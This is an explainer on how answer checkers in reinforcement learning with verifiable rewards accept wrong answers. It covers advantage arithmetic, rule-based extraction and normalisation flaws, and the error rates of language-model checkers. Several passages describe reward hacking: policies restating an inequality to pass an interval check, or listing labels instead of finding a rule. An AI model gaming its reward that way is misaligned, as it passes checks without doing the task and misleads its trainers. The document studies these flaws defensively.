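# False positives of answer checkers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

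## How an answer checker turns a response into a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems with known answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker compares each attempt with the stored answer, and the training procedure then makes the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tülu 3, an open training recipe, introduced the term, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, made the method popular. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR.

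Checkers reject some correct answers, often because the model wrote them in an unexpected form. They also accept some responses whose answer is wrong or missing, and these are false positives. During training, a false positive makes the model more likely to produce similar responses.

### One training step

The step starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem, and a reference answer, which is the stored solution. The policy (the language model in training) writes a group of responses to the prompt, called rollouts. They differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. DeepSeek-AI trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, with 512 rollouts per step (16 for each of 32 questions). That comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, too many for people to mark.

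The checker, which most papers call a verifier, gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward of equal weight for placing the reasoning inside designated tags, but only the checker's reward depends on the answer.

A reward of 1 has no fixed value in training. What counts is how it compares with the rewards of the other rollouts in the group, and the group-relative advantage expresses that comparison. It belongs to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek-R1 adopted. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

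$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage means that training will make the rollout more likely, and a negative one that it will make it less likely.

If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, a perfect checker gives each a reward of zero. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from this prompt. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If the checker mistakenly accepts one of the eight, the mean becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation becomes √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65. The other seven each get (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38, although they may be no worse than the accepted one.

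These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. The sample standard deviation divides by seven and gives +2.47 and −0.35. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative loss for GRPO, lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate.

An accepted rollout gets a larger advantage when the checker accepts fewer rollouts in its group. When rewards are only 0 or 1, that advantage is √((1 − p) / p), where p is the share of the group that the checker accepted. A single acceptance is worth +3.87 in a group of 16 and +7.94 in a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*. When half the group passes, each acceptance is worth only +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.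 A false positive therefore has the largest effect on hard problems, where few correct rollouts share the reward with it.

A false positive does a different kind of damage on an easier prompt. Suppose four of the eight rollouts are correct and the checker accepts those four plus one wrong one. With a perfect checker, the correct rollouts would have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. With the mistake, all five accepted rollouts get +0.77 and the other three get −1.29. The accepted wrong rollout therefore goes from −1 to +0.77, and each correct rollout's advantage shrinks by nearly a quarter.

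The training procedure then adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens (the word fragments a model generates one at a time) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower it in rollouts with a negative advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the policy generated the rollout, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. Both limit the size of the change regardless of whether the checker's verdict was right.

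In the version of GRPO that rewards only outcomes, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose a 600-token response starts soundly but makes an algebra mistake, and the checker accepts its wrong final number. All 600 tokens get an advantage of +2.65, including the mistake, the opening phrase and the layout. A false positive therefore reinforces the reasoning as well as the answer. Similarly, when the checker rejects a correct response, its good steps are discouraged too.

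Later variants change the calculation but still reward false positives. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, so the lone false positive in the group of eight gets +0.875 instead of +2.65. DAPO discards any group whose rollouts all have the same reward, but it keeps a group of wrong answers if the checker accepts just one of them. As Gupta and Joshi point out, an idealised analysis shows that GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the reference policy, but the analysis holds for any binary reward, so "success" means whatever the checker accepts.

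### Rules and models as checkers

A rule-based checker is a program that extracts the final answer, normalises it by removing differences of spacing or notation, and tests whether the result equals the reference. The test may compare strings, numbers within a tolerance, or algebraic expressions. DeepSeek-AI required the model to give its final answer to mathematics problems in a set format, for example inside a box, so that a program could find it. The text before the final answer does not affect the verdict. Such a program is weak because somebody has to foresee every acceptable form of an answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rules often miss equivalent answers, such as 0.5π and 90° in geometry, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers, though they also produce false positives.

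A model-based checker is a language model that receives the reference answer, the response and sometimes the question, and judges whether the response agrees with the reference answer. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this or fine-tune one on labelled verdicts. A generative checker writes out an analysis before its verdict, while a discriminative one outputs the verdict directly. Neither kind needs a separate rule to match 3 hours with 180 minutes. But the verdict depends on all the text the checker receives, so wording unrelated to the answer can change it.

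Some training runs combine rules with a model. Huang and colleagues apply the rules first and pass a response to the model only if the rules reject it. This recovers correct answers written in notation the rules don't cover. It cannot remove the rules' false positives, because the model never checks responses the rules accepted, and the model can add false positives of its own.

### Error rates

Suppose a checker has marked 1,000 rollouts and somebody has then established which of them were correct. The counts below are invented.

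| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 340 (true positives) | 60 (false negatives) | 400 |
| Incorrect response | 30 (false positives) | 570 (true negatives) | 600 |
| Total | 370 | 630 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that the checker accepts (30 of 600, or 5%). The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects (60 of 400, or 15%). Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct (340 of 370, or about 92%). Recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts (340 of 400, or 85%), which equals 1 minus the FNR.

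Precision has no such fixed relation to the FPR and can't be converted into it without knowing how many of the responses were correct. If the checker's two error rates stay the same but a weaker policy gets only 100 of 1,000 problems right, the checker accepts 85 correct responses and 45 incorrect ones, and its precision falls to about 65%. High precision measured on a strong model's output is therefore poor evidence about a training run that starts from a weak model. Huang and colleagues report precision and recall, while *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tracks FPR and FNR.

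All four measures require a trusted verdict to compare with the checker's. Egashira and colleagues call the average of these trusted verdicts the oracle reward, to distinguish it from the imperfect checker's reward, which the policy trains on. They worked with decimal arithmetic, where a program can determine whether an answer is correct. For mathematics more generally, Huang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o as the oracle, after comparing its labels with human labels on 1,000 examples. GPT-4o is a reasonable substitute, but it is also a model-based checker and makes errors.

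Researchers often plot the checker reward and the oracle reward side by side. If the checker reward climbs while the oracle reward falls, that clearly signals a problem, but a small gap between them doesn't show that the checker is accurate. In the table, the checker's average reward is 0.37 and the oracle's is 0.40, so the checker looks slightly too strict even though it rewarded 30 wrong responses. False negatives offset these false positives in the average, but not in training, where each verdict acts on a particular response.

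### Wrong answers and unsupported answers

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6 in the numerator with the 6 in the denominator. This method is invalid, but any checker that compares only final answers will accept the response because 1/4 is correct. Every token of the invalid cancellation then receives the response's advantage.

Whether this is a false positive depends on what the designer wants to reward. Gupta and Joshi make that choice explicit by defining errors against an intended reward. The intended reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct, and by that standard accepting the 1/4 is a true positive. If the reward should reflect valid reasoning, accepting the same response is a false positive.

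DeepSeek-AI used both standards in one project. When it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, it rewarded final answers and deliberately placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Later, to select examples for supervised training, it also used its model DeepSeek-V3 to judge some of the data. The sample prompt for that judge defines a correct response as one that matches the reference "in both reasoning process and final conclusion". The response with the cancelled sixes earns full reward under the first standard and should fail under the second.

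The choice of standard also changes the measured rates. Suppose that 40 of the 340 true positives in the table reached the right answer by invalid steps. Under the stricter standard, these 40 count as false positives, which brings the totals to 70 false positives and 640 incorrect responses. The FPR rises from 5% to about 11% and precision falls from 92% to 81%, although the checker is the same. An FPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard was used. Papers on RLVR that use the term "false positive" without comment usually mean accepted responses with wrong final answers, partly because these are much easier to count than right answers with invalid steps, which can be found only by reading the reasoning.

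### Why early work preferred rules

DeepSeek-AI gave two reasons for avoiding neural reward models, which are learned models that score responses, on reasoning tasks. Such models were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy finds flaws in the reward and scores well without doing the task. They also needed retraining, which took computing power and complicated the procedure. The need for retraining had already come up in *DeepSeekMath*, which used GRPO with a learned reward model. Its iterative version kept retraining that model on fresh samples mixed with 10% of older data, because an old reward model may no longer suit a policy that has changed. A program that compares answers does not need this retraining.

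DeepSeek-AI had its own evidence for the first reason. When it trained a policy against a reward model that scored helpfulness and had been trained on preference data, the reward went up while performance on Codeforces programming problems went down. In the final training of DeepSeek-R1, the company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

The failure of a learned model does not show how often a program accepts wrong answers, so this evidence did not warrant the confidence that others placed in rules. Gupta and Joshi cite a paper on the PRIME method that calls exact match unhackable, and an earlier survey that presents RLVR as having effectively eliminated reward hacking.

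It also does not settle the case against model-based checkers, because the helpfulness model scored responses by learned preference, while a model-based checker has the much narrower job of comparing a response with a known answer. DeepSeek-AI described language models that do this, along with rules, as a robust defence against reward hacking, particularly where the answer is a phrase or a single sentence. Huang and colleagues later found that some model-based checkers could be hacked.

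Rule-based checking also limited the tasks a model could train on. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine, and its science questions were all multiple choice. As developers extend RLVR to medicine, science and open-ended writing, fewer of the tasks have an answer that a program can match, so language models grade more of the responses.

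## How rule-based checkers come to accept wrong answers

A rule-based checker can accept a wrong answer because of a flaw in any of its three steps: extraction, normalisation and comparison. It can also accept one because the answer key contains an error. Many of these flaws are visible in published code and documentation, but few researchers have counted how often real responses trigger them.

### Extraction

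Developers have to decide which part of a response counts as its final answer. ModelScope adapted the checker in *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* from the evaluation code of the Qwen2.5-Math models for use in a training framework. This checker takes the answer from the last box in the response. If there is no box, it takes whatever follows "the answer is" or "final answer is". If those phrases are missing too, it takes the last number anywhere in the text.

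The last-number rule is the loosest. If the reference answer is 12 and a response with no box or stated answer breaks off at "we still have to check the other 12 cases", the program extracts 12 and gives full reward.

The same program also extracts an answer from the reference, and it can extract the wrong one. If a dataset stores the reference 3/4 without a box, the program finds neither a box nor the expected words, so it falls back on the last number and uses 4 as the reference. As written, the code would then accept a boxed 4 and reject a boxed 3/4.

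Other frameworks leave the choice to the user. XTuner's checker for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, requires the number to follow four hash marks by default, but has a flexible mode that takes the last number it finds. *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument* (2026), a small study on the forum LessWrong, compared taking the last number with a lenient and a strict reading of answer tags. Taking the last number was the most accurate on fixed responses, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.938, against 0.813 for the lenient reading and 0.473 for the strict one. But it was the worst training reward, producing a model with an accuracy of 0.320, against 0.460 and 0.480 for the other two rules. A repeat might change the order, but an extraction rule can evidently score well on fixed responses and still make a poor reward.

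Math-Verify, a checking library from Hugging Face, tries search patterns in order of priority, works backwards from the last match and returns the first one it can parse as mathematics, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Math-Verify*, a copy of the library's documentation. If a model garbles its final answer, the library can go back to an earlier expression, which may happen to equal the reference answer. Hugging Face also advises against combining the search for multiple-choice letters with other searches, because it often picks up a stray A, B, C or D from the text. For training rewards, the company recommends switching off the repair of malformed LaTeX (the notation in which models write formulas), so that only a fully valid answer earns the reward.

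Details like these determine how a checker handles a response with several answers. If a model boxes 12 and later boxes 15, ModelScope's program reads only the 15. If the model writes "12 or 15" in one box, the program compares the whole string with the reference and rejects it. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* keeps only the last 300 characters before looking for an answer, so a contradictory answer earlier in the response has no effect. Nobody appears to have published how often rule-based checkers accept multiple, hedged or range answers.

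Some checkers are designed to reward a wrong answer if they can find it in the response. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library has a reward for competition mathematics that by default gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer inside valid answer tags. GRPO can give the 0.1 the same effect as a full reward, because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If only one of eight wrong responses in a group has valid tags, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the checker had mistakenly given it a reward of 1.

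### Normalisation and comparison

Normalisation deletes differences that usually don't matter so that equivalent answers match. When a deleted difference does matter, a wrong answer also matches the correct one.

Units are the simplest case. Math-Verify turns "10 cm" into 10, and ModelScope's program deletes every word on a long list that includes "hour", "minute", "monkey" and "soldier". It reduces both "3 hours" and "3 minutes" to 3, so it accepts one when the correct answer is the other. It also rejects "180 minutes" when the correct answer is "3 hours", because it compares 180 with 3. The list includes single-letter abbreviations such as a, c and m, so in an algebra problem the program reduces both x + a and x + c to "x+" and treats them as equal.

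ModelScope's program removes commas from numbers because they often separate thousands, and it also removes a pair of outer parentheses. It therefore turns the point (1,2) into the number 12, so when the correct answer is (1,2), it accepts a response that boxes 12.

The comparison can be too lenient even when normalisation leaves both answers intact. To allow for percentages, the program accepts a number if it equals the reference, the reference divided by 100, or the reference multiplied by 100. If a question asks how many seats a hall has and the reference is 50, the program also accepts 0.5 and 5,000. It compares the endpoints of intervals but ignores the type of bracket, so it accepts [0,1), which contains 0 but not 1, as a match for (0,1], which contains 1 but not 0.

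Hugging Face's Math-Verify rejects an inequality when the reference answer is an interval, to prevent reward hacking, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Suppose the task is to solve x² − 3x + 2 < 0 and the reference is the interval (1,2). Without this rule, a model could repeat the inequality, which describes the same set of numbers, and be marked correct without solving anything. Math-Verify does accept an interval when the reference is an inequality, and users can turn the protection off.

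### Off-by-one answers

Reading code reveals individual flaws, but a systematic test needs many answers whose correct verdict is certain. In the single-author preprint *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) made such answers by altering 4,990 reference answers with 43 transformations. Of the reference answers, 2,000 were synthetic and the rest came from datasets such as GSM8K and MATH. Some transformations, such as adding a full stop after ½, preserve the meaning, so rejecting the result is a false negative. Others, such as adding 1 to a number, change the meaning, so accepting the result is a false positive. The method needs no human or language model to judge the answers.

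Xin ran four checker implementations and collected 307,420 verdicts. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, one for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser derived from DeepSeekMath's. The fourth tries exact string equality, then numerical equality within a tolerance, then symbolic equality.

The false positives came from the cascade's relative tolerance, which lets an answer differ from the reference by up to 0.01%. For a reference of 10,000, the permitted difference is 1, so 10,001 passes, but for a reference of 9,000 it is 0.9, so 9,001 fails. Xin found that the cascade accepted all 206 off-by-one answers with references of 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 with smaller references. The other three implementations rejected every off-by-one answer.

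Overall, the cascade accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers, but that rate depends on how many references in the sample were large. It would be zero on a dataset of small integers and 100% on a dataset of large ones. The permitted error also grows with the reference. When the reference is 250,000, any integer within 25 of it passes. An answer rounded to five significant figures passes at any size, so a model that writes 123,460 for 123,456 gets full reward. ModelScope's program has the same relative tolerance, so it shares this flaw with Xin's reference cascade.

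A relative tolerance is reasonable for measured quantities and decimal approximations, but not for counting problems and number theory, where 10,001 is wrong if the correct answer is 10,000. The checker cannot distinguish these cases unless the developer supplies the answer type along with the reference.

Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections. Otherwise, a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would appear to have an FPR of zero. The cascade returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the meaning-preserving variants it should have handled and failed to parse the rest. The 16.0% is not an FPR on real responses, because models don't produce the transformed answers in equal proportions. Xin ran no training, so the figure is also not evidence that a policy would learn to round its answers.

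### Wrong references and lucky guesses

A checker that extracts and compares answers perfectly will still accept a wrong answer if it matches an error in the answer key. Suppose the correct answer is 42 but the key has 24. Of eight rollouts, seven get 42 and one arrives at 24 by mistake. The checker produces one false positive and seven false negatives, so training reinforces the mistaken rollout and discourages the seven correct ones.

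The harm from a wrong reference answer depends on whether the policy ever writes the same wrong answer. A random misprint will rarely match any of the policy's answers, and when nothing matches, every rollout gets zero reward and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A match is more likely if the reference contains a common mistake, such as a forgotten negative root, or if it was generated by another language model that tends to make the same mistakes as the policy.

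Estimates of how many references are wrong vary widely by dataset. Gupta and Joshi cite annotation errors in 62% of a sample of text-to-SQL problems, which ask for a database query, and wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They also describe an experiment that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately false labels. Of these, 16.4% were actually correct, because the original reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

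Sometimes the question is flawed, so no reference answer can be correct. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) introduced MathQ-Verify, a filter for such questions, and a test set of 2,147 questions that people had checked twice. With several models voting, the filter reached about 90% precision but only 63% recall. Cleaning the questions before training therefore helps but does not fully solve the problem.

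A checker with a correct answer key still rewards lucky guesses, and these are common when there are few possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that guesses at random gets one rollout in four right on average, and a group of eight rollouts has a 90% chance of including at least one correct answer. If the answer can be any integer from 0 to 999, that chance falls below 1%. A lucky guess is a false positive only if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning.

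A policy can also avoid the intended task without guessing. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the model is supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tests only the labels the rule predicts. Models trained with RLVR instead listed the labels one by one, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

### Why 99% precision is weaker than it sounds

In the best-known measurements of rule-based checkers on real responses, false positives were rare. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, generated two responses to each and had GPT-4o label all 8,000. They reported results for three checkers on the responses of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was above 99% in every case except Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, the hardest set for the checkers, where it was 98.8%.

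Recall varied more. The 86% average that the paper highlights is for the simplest checker, which comes from the Verl training framework and mostly matches strings. Its recall fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1. The other two, Math-Verify and the Qwen-Math checker, averaged 92% to 93%.

Precision falls when fewer responses are correct, so a checker's 99% precision may not hold in training. Suppose a checker marks 10,000 responses, half of them correct, with a recall of 86% and a precision of 99%. It accepts 4,300 correct responses and about 43 of the 5,000 incorrect ones, so its false positive rate is just under 0.9%. If both error rates stay the same on harder prompts, the counts change as follows.

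| Share of responses that are correct | Correct and accepted | Incorrect and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 | 43 | 99% |
| 10% | 860 | 78 | 92% |
| 1% | 86 | 86 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 87 | 9% |

When only 1% of answers to a prompt are correct, half of the accepted responses are wrong. A lone accepted response also gets its largest advantage on such prompts. At this false positive rate, if errors are independent, the checker has about a 13% chance of accepting at least one response in a group of 16 wrong ones. But the errors may be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. If false positives cluster in the same way, they will affect fewer prompts, but the checker will accept several wrong responses on each.

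The constant FPR is an assumption, and the real rate could be higher or lower on hard prompts. The tables in Huang and colleagues' paper can be used to estimate roughly how the FPR varies between datasets. On Skywork-OR1, about 18% of the responses that Math-Verify rejected were correct. Combined with Math-Verify's precision and recall, this implies an FPR of about 1.9%. The same calculation gives 0.5% to 1.3% on the other three datasets. It also implies that the model answered between 54% and 87% of the questions correctly, far more than a weak policy would on hard problems.

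Such small rates are also near the limit of what the labels can measure. GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.98), but mislabeling one or two responses per hundred would produce an error as large as the rates themselves. The researchers also asked GPT-4o only whether the extracted answer matched the reference and told it not to solve the problem. A response that matched a wrong reference therefore counted as correct, and the test could not detect such false positives.

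### The false negatives that push developers towards language models

For most developers, the more visible problem is that rules reject correct answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* lists correct answers that an earlier checker for the company's public ranking of models had marked wrong. In one case, the model had boxed the correct number, 5, in the middle of a sentence, and the checker extracted nothing. Huang and colleagues found that a rule rejected a correct answer because the model had written out the formula for a binomial coefficient instead of using its symbol.

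Many such failures come from formatting rather than difficult mathematics. In Xin's audit, spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of the Math-Verify configuration that reads LaTeX, and a full stop after a fraction was enough to change the verdict. The four implementations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten but equivalent answers. Part of that spread comes from different test items, because each score covers only the forms that the implementation is supposed to handle, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. A better comparison uses the same pairs for both Math-Verify configurations, which disagreed on 49.9% of them.

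The largest count comes from the work on TinyV, a small language model trained to recover wrongly rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, most often rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. This figure is a share of rejected responses, whereas the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that a checker rejects. A checker with an FNR of only 14% would produce the same figure if about 82% of all responses were correct and the checker rejected every wrong one. Gupta and Joshi also cite a rule-based checker with an FNR of 10.4% and no false positives on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

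Better formatting rules could recover many of these answers, but they help less as answers become more varied. Huang and colleagues found that recall fell as models became stronger, because they solved problems whose answers were harder to match. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance questions, the three checkers recognised only 35%, 47% and 58% of correct answers, though precision was still 98% or above. A developer who trains on such questions with rules alone discards roughly half or more of the correct responses. Letting a language model compare the answers, for every response or only for those the rules reject, can avoid much of that loss.

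## How often language-model checkers accept ordinary wrong answers

Language models recover many of the correct answers that rules miss, but they also accept some wrong answers from genuine attempts at a problem. The rate varies widely between checkers. The best that Huang and colleagues tested accepted roughly 2% of the wrong answers that rules had rejected, while small general-purpose models accepted two or three times as many. In another paper, a judge that apparently worked without a reference answer did no better than chance.

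### What the checker reads and how it answers

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write the reward from a reference-based checker as R(q, gt, r), where q is the question, gt is the reference answer (the "ground truth") and r is the response. A checker with gt in its prompt only has to compare two answers, whereas a checker without it has to work out whether the answer is right, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

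Developers choose how much of q and r to give the checker. Huang and colleagues first extracted the final answer, so their checkers never received the reasoning. They gave general-purpose models only the reference and the extracted answer, to discourage overthinking. Models fine-tuned as checkers also got the question, which a checker sometimes needs. If the reference is 0.33 and the response says 1/3, only the question shows whether a rounded value was wanted. Yan and colleagues instead had the checker judge the complete response, so it also had to find the final answer, and persuasive but mistaken reasoning could sway it.

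The prompt also specifies the format of the verdict. In Huang and colleagues' version, the checker writes a boxed 1 if the two answers are mathematically equivalent and a boxed 0 if they are not, and a program converts that number into the reward.

Given the reference π/4 and the answer 45°, one generative checker converted degrees to radians in its written analysis, found the angles equal and accepted the answer. Such analysis takes time, and Yan and colleagues report that generative checking takes about as much computation as producing the rollouts. Generative checking can also fail on easy cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, accepted only 72% to 78% of correct answers when it judged every response, fewer than Math-Verify did. Huang and colleagues attribute such results to small models overthinking simple comparisons. They also ran their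 reasoning models with some randomness in word choice, so the same answer could pass once and fail the next time.

Discriminative checkers such as xVerify skip the analysis. They are cheaper to run, but they have no room to work through a long conversion.

### Answers that the rules had rejected

To see what a language model adds to a rule-based checker, Huang and colleagues had ten language models judge responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that Math-Verify had not accepted.

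The responses left over after rule-based matching are harder to judge than an ordinary sample, because the rules have already removed the easy matches. The correct answers that remain tend to need a conversion or some algebra to match the reference answer. They are also scarce, which lowers precision. A baseline that guessed at random had an average precision of 0.17, so only about 17% of the leftovers were correct. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, had a precision of at least 0.98 on each dataset when it judged all the responses, but averaged only 0.84 on the leftovers.

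The false-positive rate can be recovered from these figures. If π is the share of correct answers, P the precision and R the recall, then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi R\,(1-P)}{P\,(1-\pi)}$$

If 170 of 1,000 leftovers are correct and 830 are wrong, Qwen2.5-7B accepts about 87 of the correct ones, given its recall of 0.51. Its precision of 0.84 implies about 103 acceptances in total, so it also accepts about 16 or 17 wrong answers, or 2% of the 830. The last column below shows the same calculation for other checkers, using averages over four datasets.

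| Checker | Precision | Recall | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 4.7% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a checker | 0.73 | 0.62 | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.51 | 2.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.8% |
| General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 2.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B and General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to check answers, accept wrong answers at about the same rate. General-Verifier has higher precision because it accepts many more of the correct answers. Fine-tuning the 1.5B reasoning model similarly raised precision from 0.68 to 0.73 without changing the implied false-positive rate. However, only the trained checkers saw the question, so comparing them with the untrained ones does not isolate the effect of training.

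These rates are rough. A random guesser should accept half of the correct answers, but on the DeepScaleR dataset it accepted only 30%, which suggests that the sample contained few correct answers. The averages also hide harder datasets such as Skywork-OR1, where Qwen2.5-7B's precision fell to 0.64 and its implied false positive rate rose to about 4%.

When a language model works behind a rule-based checker, its false positives add to the first checker's, so even a low FPR can matter. Huang and colleagues say that such hybrids keep precision above 98%, but their table lists several at about 95% on Skywork-OR1. One of these combines Math-Verify with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Math-Verify alone has an implied FPR of about 1.9% on that dataset, and adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B raises it to about 8%. With xVerify-3B as the second checker instead, precision stays at 99%.

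As with the rules, precision would fall with a weaker policy. If only 1% of the leftovers were correct, General-Verifier's would be about 31%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rate for TinyV, the small model that rechecks answers rejected by rules. In a pool of rejected responses, TinyV accepted 3% of the wrong answers and 93% of the correct ones. In one training run, it overturned about 27% of the rejections it reviewed. If the same error rates applied there, roughly 8% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The paper's appendix does not give the sample size for the 3% and 93% rates or the source of the true labels.

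### VerifyBench and its harder version

Developers already use language-model checkers to train large models. Yan and colleagues cite Seed1.5-Thinking, a ByteDance reasoning model that was trained with rewards from such a checker. Yet most tests of reward models measured how well they pick the better of two responses, not how well they judge whether a single response agrees with a reference answer.

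VerifyBench tests whether a checker can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It has 1,000 questions from 41 sources, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The responses come from 22 language models. At least two people labelled each response, and another annotator settled disagreements. The answers are divided equally among numbers, expressions, multiple-choice selections and short text.

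Yan and colleagues publish accuracy rather than error rates, but the equal split makes it possible to recover the sum of the two. With accuracy a,

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR} = 2a - 1$$

J is Youden's J, a measure of how well a checker separates correct from incorrect responses. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often. An accuracy of 95.9% means that FPR and FNR add up to 8.3%, so neither can be higher than that.

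| Checker | Accuracy on VerifyBench | FPR + FNR | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 8.3% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 8.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 13.7% | 72.6% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 14.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-3B | 90.4% | 19.3% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 66.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 78.1% | 33.9% |
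| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 100% | 70.9% |

The large models do well here, but most of the small ones do not. Math-Verify scored low mainly because it judged only 55% of multiple-choice answers and 52% of text answers correctly, little better than if it had rejected every answer.

To build VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues generated about 1.45 million responses, had five language models judge them and kept only those on which the models split three to two. People then labelled 2,000 of these, and 1,000 went into the final test, of which 291 were correct and 709 wrong.

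Because so many of the responses are wrong, strict checkers score well on this test. A program that rejected every response would score 70.9%, about the same as Qwen3-32B and slightly below GPT-4o. Math-Verify scores higher than both models. The paper's text gives 72.4% as the highest score, but its table lists two scores of 87.9%.

The test contains 291 correct responses and 709 wrong ones, so a checker's total errors can limit how low or high its FPR could be. Llama-3.1-8B made 568 errors. Even if it rejected all 291 correct responses, it must have accepted at least 277 wrong ones, or 39% of the 709. By the same reasoning, Microsoft's phi-4 accepted at least 20% of the wrong responses. gpt-oss-120b made 121 errors in all, so its FPR cannot exceed 17%. The minimums assume that every error was a wrong verdict, not a failure to give one.

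These results don't measure how often the checkers accept wrong answers in ordinary use, because the test consists of cases chosen because some judges got them wrong. The scores of the five judges used to choose the cases, including Qwen3-32B, are especially uninformative. Those judges had split three to two on every response, so their average accuracy could not go much above 60%, and in the published table it is 60.6%.

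*CompassVerifier* (2025) introduced a family of models trained to check answers in many subjects, along with a test set called VerifierBench. In Yan and colleagues' results, the largest CompassVerifier model ties with gpt-oss-120b on the disputed cases but scores lower on the ordinary ones. Multiple-choice questions make up 43% of VerifyBench-Hard, and they raise the trained checkers' overall scores. CompassVerifier-32B judged 96% of them correctly, compared with 81% of the numerical answers. The smallest xVerify model scored 92% on multiple-choice questions and 60% on numerical answers.

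The names are easy to confuse because Cai and colleagues cite another benchmark called VerifyBench, by Li and colleagues, which compares checkers across subjects. The newest checkers in Yan and colleagues' tables date from August 2025, so current models may well do better.

### The 33.6% figure from MATH-500

Cai and colleagues report a much higher figure in an appendix. They ran two checkers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to the 500 problems in MATH-500. The language-model judge produced 168 false positives (33.6%) and 81 false negatives (16.2%), while the rule-based checker produced no false positives and 52 false negatives (10.4%).

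All four percentages are shares of the 500 responses, not of the incorrect or correct ones, so they are not FPRs or FNRs in the usual sense. The 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi give as a rule-based checker's FNR on MATH-500 matches this count, and it is not an FNR in the usual sense either.

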